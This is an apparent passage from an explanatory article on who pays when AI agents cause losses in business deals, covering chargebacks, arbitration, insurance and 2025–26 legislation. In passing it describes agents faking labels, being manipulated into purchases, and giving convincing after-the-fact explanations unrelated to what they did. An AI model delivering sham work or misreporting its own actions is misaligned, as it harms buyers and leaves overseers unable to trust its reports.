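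| C faked its share of the labels | B | $2,200 | $200 | B, which may recover only $50 from C |

In the last case, B could owe A $2,200 and be $2,150 short after collecting from C. That would wipe out its profit from about 27 honest jobs. B should either agree to the same liability limit with C that it has with A, or check C's labels before passing them on.

### Why nobody sues for $200

A valid claim may not be worth bringing. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of collecting the money. A claim for $2,200 is then worth $770 on average, and a claim for $200 is worth $70. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would use up the $770 in under three hours and the $70 in 14 minutes, before any court fees or translation costs.

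If B is in another country, A may have to sue there or ask a court there to enforce a judgment from home. The EU has a procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 that uses standard forms and doesn't require a lawyer. A treaty that makes foreign judgments easier to enforce took effect for the UK in July 2025. But neither helps if B has no assets or A can't find out who owns B's wallet.

A dishonest seller could exploit this. If B cheated 1,000 buyers in different countries out of $200 each, it would take $200,000, and each buyer might sensibly decide not to sue. A marketplace could make these claims worth pursuing by refunding the buyers and then trying to recover the total from B.

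### Chargebacks when an agent used the card

A chargeback avoids the cost of a lawsuit, but it would recover at most $200 of the $2,200 that A lost. Card networks also sort disputes by reason. Sham labels from B or C would count as goods or services "not as described", but a purchase by a manipulated agent fits the fraud category less well, because A did give the agent permission to pay.

US law protects consumers against unauthorised debit payments. This protection generally doesn't apply if they gave their card or code to the person who made the payment, unless they had already told the bank that the person was no longer allowed to use it. It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under this rule. The Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's assistant was not a person under the anti-hacking law, but that doesn't settle what the word means in a banking rule. These consumer protections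 don't cover business accounts, so A would have to rely on the card network's rules and its contract with its bank.

A signed mandate can help either side. If A's agent paid $280 under a $250 mandate, the document would support A. If the agent paid D $249, D could use the same document to argue that A had consented.

Agents could also make disputes more common. Stewart Gloster and colleagues expect financial agents to dispute charges on their owners' behalf. A person might not bother to contest a $10 purchase, but an agent could contest every purchase in seconds. Payment processors often charge the seller a fee of $15 or more for each dispute, so even weak complaints could do an honest seller real damage.

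### Arbitration and the missing record

In arbitration, the two firms agree to let a private tribunal decide their dispute. Its main advantage across borders is that courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. When they make the deal, A's and B's agents should include an arbitration clause that names the rules, the place and the governing law. Adding the clause after the labels have failed would be difficult, because B would have no reason to accept it.

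Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that agents today complete exchanges without recording what they agreed about liability or where to settle a dispute. If each agent keeps its own record of the deal and the two differ, a tribunal has no obvious reason to prefer either. It may also be unable to tell whether an agent was following its owner's policy.

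One proposed remedy, "trust in depth", links an identifiable person, the company that person represents, the agreement and the agent's authority. A permanent record that neither firm controls would show who agreed to which terms, when, and under which country's law. A blockchain could hold this record. Under the proposal, arbitration bodies would extend their existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones, and the safeguards would grow with the value of the deal.

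McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association and Fisher runs the technology company Integra Ledger, so both organisations could benefit from the proposal. Their diagnosis still seems right, but they overstate the protection when they claim that a bad actor would have to defeat all four layers at once. B could be a real company with a properly authorised agent and a perfect contract, and still deliver sham labels.

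For the labelling job, a tribunal would need several kinds of evidence:

| Question | Useful evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the deal? | Company credentials and payment records | Somebody may have stolen a key |
| Was the purchase within the agent's authority? | The mandate and receipts | They don't show what influenced the agent |
| What did B promise? | The signed order, with label definitions and an error limit | It can't clarify a vague promise |
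| What did B deliver? | The file, matched to the hash that B recorded | A match doesn't show that the labels are right |
| Were the labels bad? | An expert's labels for a random sample | Experts may disagree |
| How did it happen? | Logs of messages, model versions and instructions, and signed work records from each firm | The firm that wrote a log may have changed it |
| Did the labels cause A's loss? | A's records of the decisions it based on them | Other mistakes may have contributed |

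A should not rely on the agent's later explanation of its actions. A language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with what happened, and running it again may give a different result. Logs are better evidence if a third party received a hash of them at the time, though they may be hard to get. UNCITRAL lists operation logs among the information a law might require firms to disclose, but acknowledges that an outside provider may hold them and have a legal right to keep them secret.

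Automation could make arbitration cheap enough for small claims. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final award. Having a human issue the award reduces legal risk, since some laws, such as France's rules for domestic arbitration, require the arbitrator to be a person.

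An AI arbitrator would have the same weaknesses as other AI judges. Having a human check every award would help, but in a $200 dispute, half an hour of an arbitrator's time at $400 an hour would cost as much as the claim. For claims that small, it might be better to let the software decide and give the loser the right to pay for a human review.

### Insurance for agents

A could insure itself against bad purchases, or require B to have insurance that pays when B's work fails. Ordinary business policies may not cover either risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Even without these clauses, general liability policies would rarely have paid for A's $2,000 loss, because they mainly cover injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation.

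Professional liability insurance is more relevant because it covers financial losses from bad work, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other types of policy. Payment fraud cover often applies only if somebody deceived an employee, and an insurer could argue that A's agent is not an employee.

A few specialist insurance products are available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start of the policy. For example, the policy could pay if B's agent was 95% accurate when it began and later fell to 85%. This would help when a model changes but keeps the same name, though somebody has to measure its accuracy at the start and again after the loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting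 Company links its insurance to AIUC-1, so an agent has to pass an inspection before it can be insured.

A policy for one labelling job would make little sense, because business policies often require the customer to pay the first several thousand dollars of a loss. A marketplace could instead insure thousands of jobs together. If 1% of jobs caused a $2,000 loss, the insurer would need to charge $20 a job to cover the losses, plus its costs and profit.

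Insurers would also have good reason to require reviews. If an expert checked 20 labels for $4 and caught two-thirds of the bad files before the buyer used them, the average loss would fall from $20 to less than $7. Cyber insurers already set similar conditions, such as requiring customers to use more than a password to log in. A policy might also require spending caps, preserved logs and new tests after each model update. A buyer that skipped a required check could lose its cover.

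The insurer's greatest difficulty is that many agents can fail together. If it insures 1,000 jobs for $2,000 each and 1% normally fail, it can expect about ten claims, or $20,000, which a premium of $20 a job would cover. But if all 1,000 sellers used the same faulty model, the claims could reach $2 million. This risk helps explain why some insurers prefer to exclude AI altogether.

### Who should pay

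The disagreement is over whether the agent's operator, its principal or the developer of its model should bear the loss. The case for holding the operator liable is mostly practical. The operator chooses the model, sets the spending limits and holds the logs, so it can often prevent a failure more cheaply than anyone else. It can also buy insurance. But a small operator can't repair a flaw in a model it rents.

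People who favour making the principal pay base their case on ordinary agency law. They argue that a firm that benefits from an agent's deals should also bear the losses from bad ones, and that the other side needs to know who will honour the contract. This rule works well for A and B, which both run their own agents. It is much less fair to a shopper who uses a company's agent, because she can't inspect the software and may have had no real choice about its settings.

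The model's developer can fix a weakness once for everyone, and may be the only party that can. Making it pay for losses would give it a stronger reason to prevent prompt injection, for instance. But the developer doesn't know that A will base a $2,000 decision on the labels. If B's job uses 1.5 million tokens at $1 per million, the developer earns $1.50. Covering even a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss would cost it $20 on average. It would have to forbid such uses or raise prices for all customers, including those whose mistakes do little harm.

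For deals between firms, it seems best to let the injured firm claim from the firm it dealt with, and let that firm pursue its own suppliers. The injured firm would then not have to work out whether the other firm's instructions, a supplier's agent or somebody's model caused the error. But if the suppliers' contracts limit their liability, the firm that dealt with the injured party may have to pay for a fault it could not have fixed. For consumer agents, the company that supplies the agent should pay first.

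### What lawmakers did in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims of AI systems to prove their claims. The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive wouldn't help A recover its $2,000, or help a shopper whose agent had merely overpaid.

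In the UK, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that some AI systems might cause harm for which nobody is liable. It raised the possibility of making AI systems legal persons, but that would help A only if the agent had money or insurance of its own. In a draft statement it consulted on in early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, took the view that AI systems are not legal persons under English law and that existing law can deal with most of the harm they cause.

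US legislation has come mainly from the states. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't settle whether the operator or the developer is liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would go further by letting people sue developers over defective AI systems as they can sue the makers of other products.
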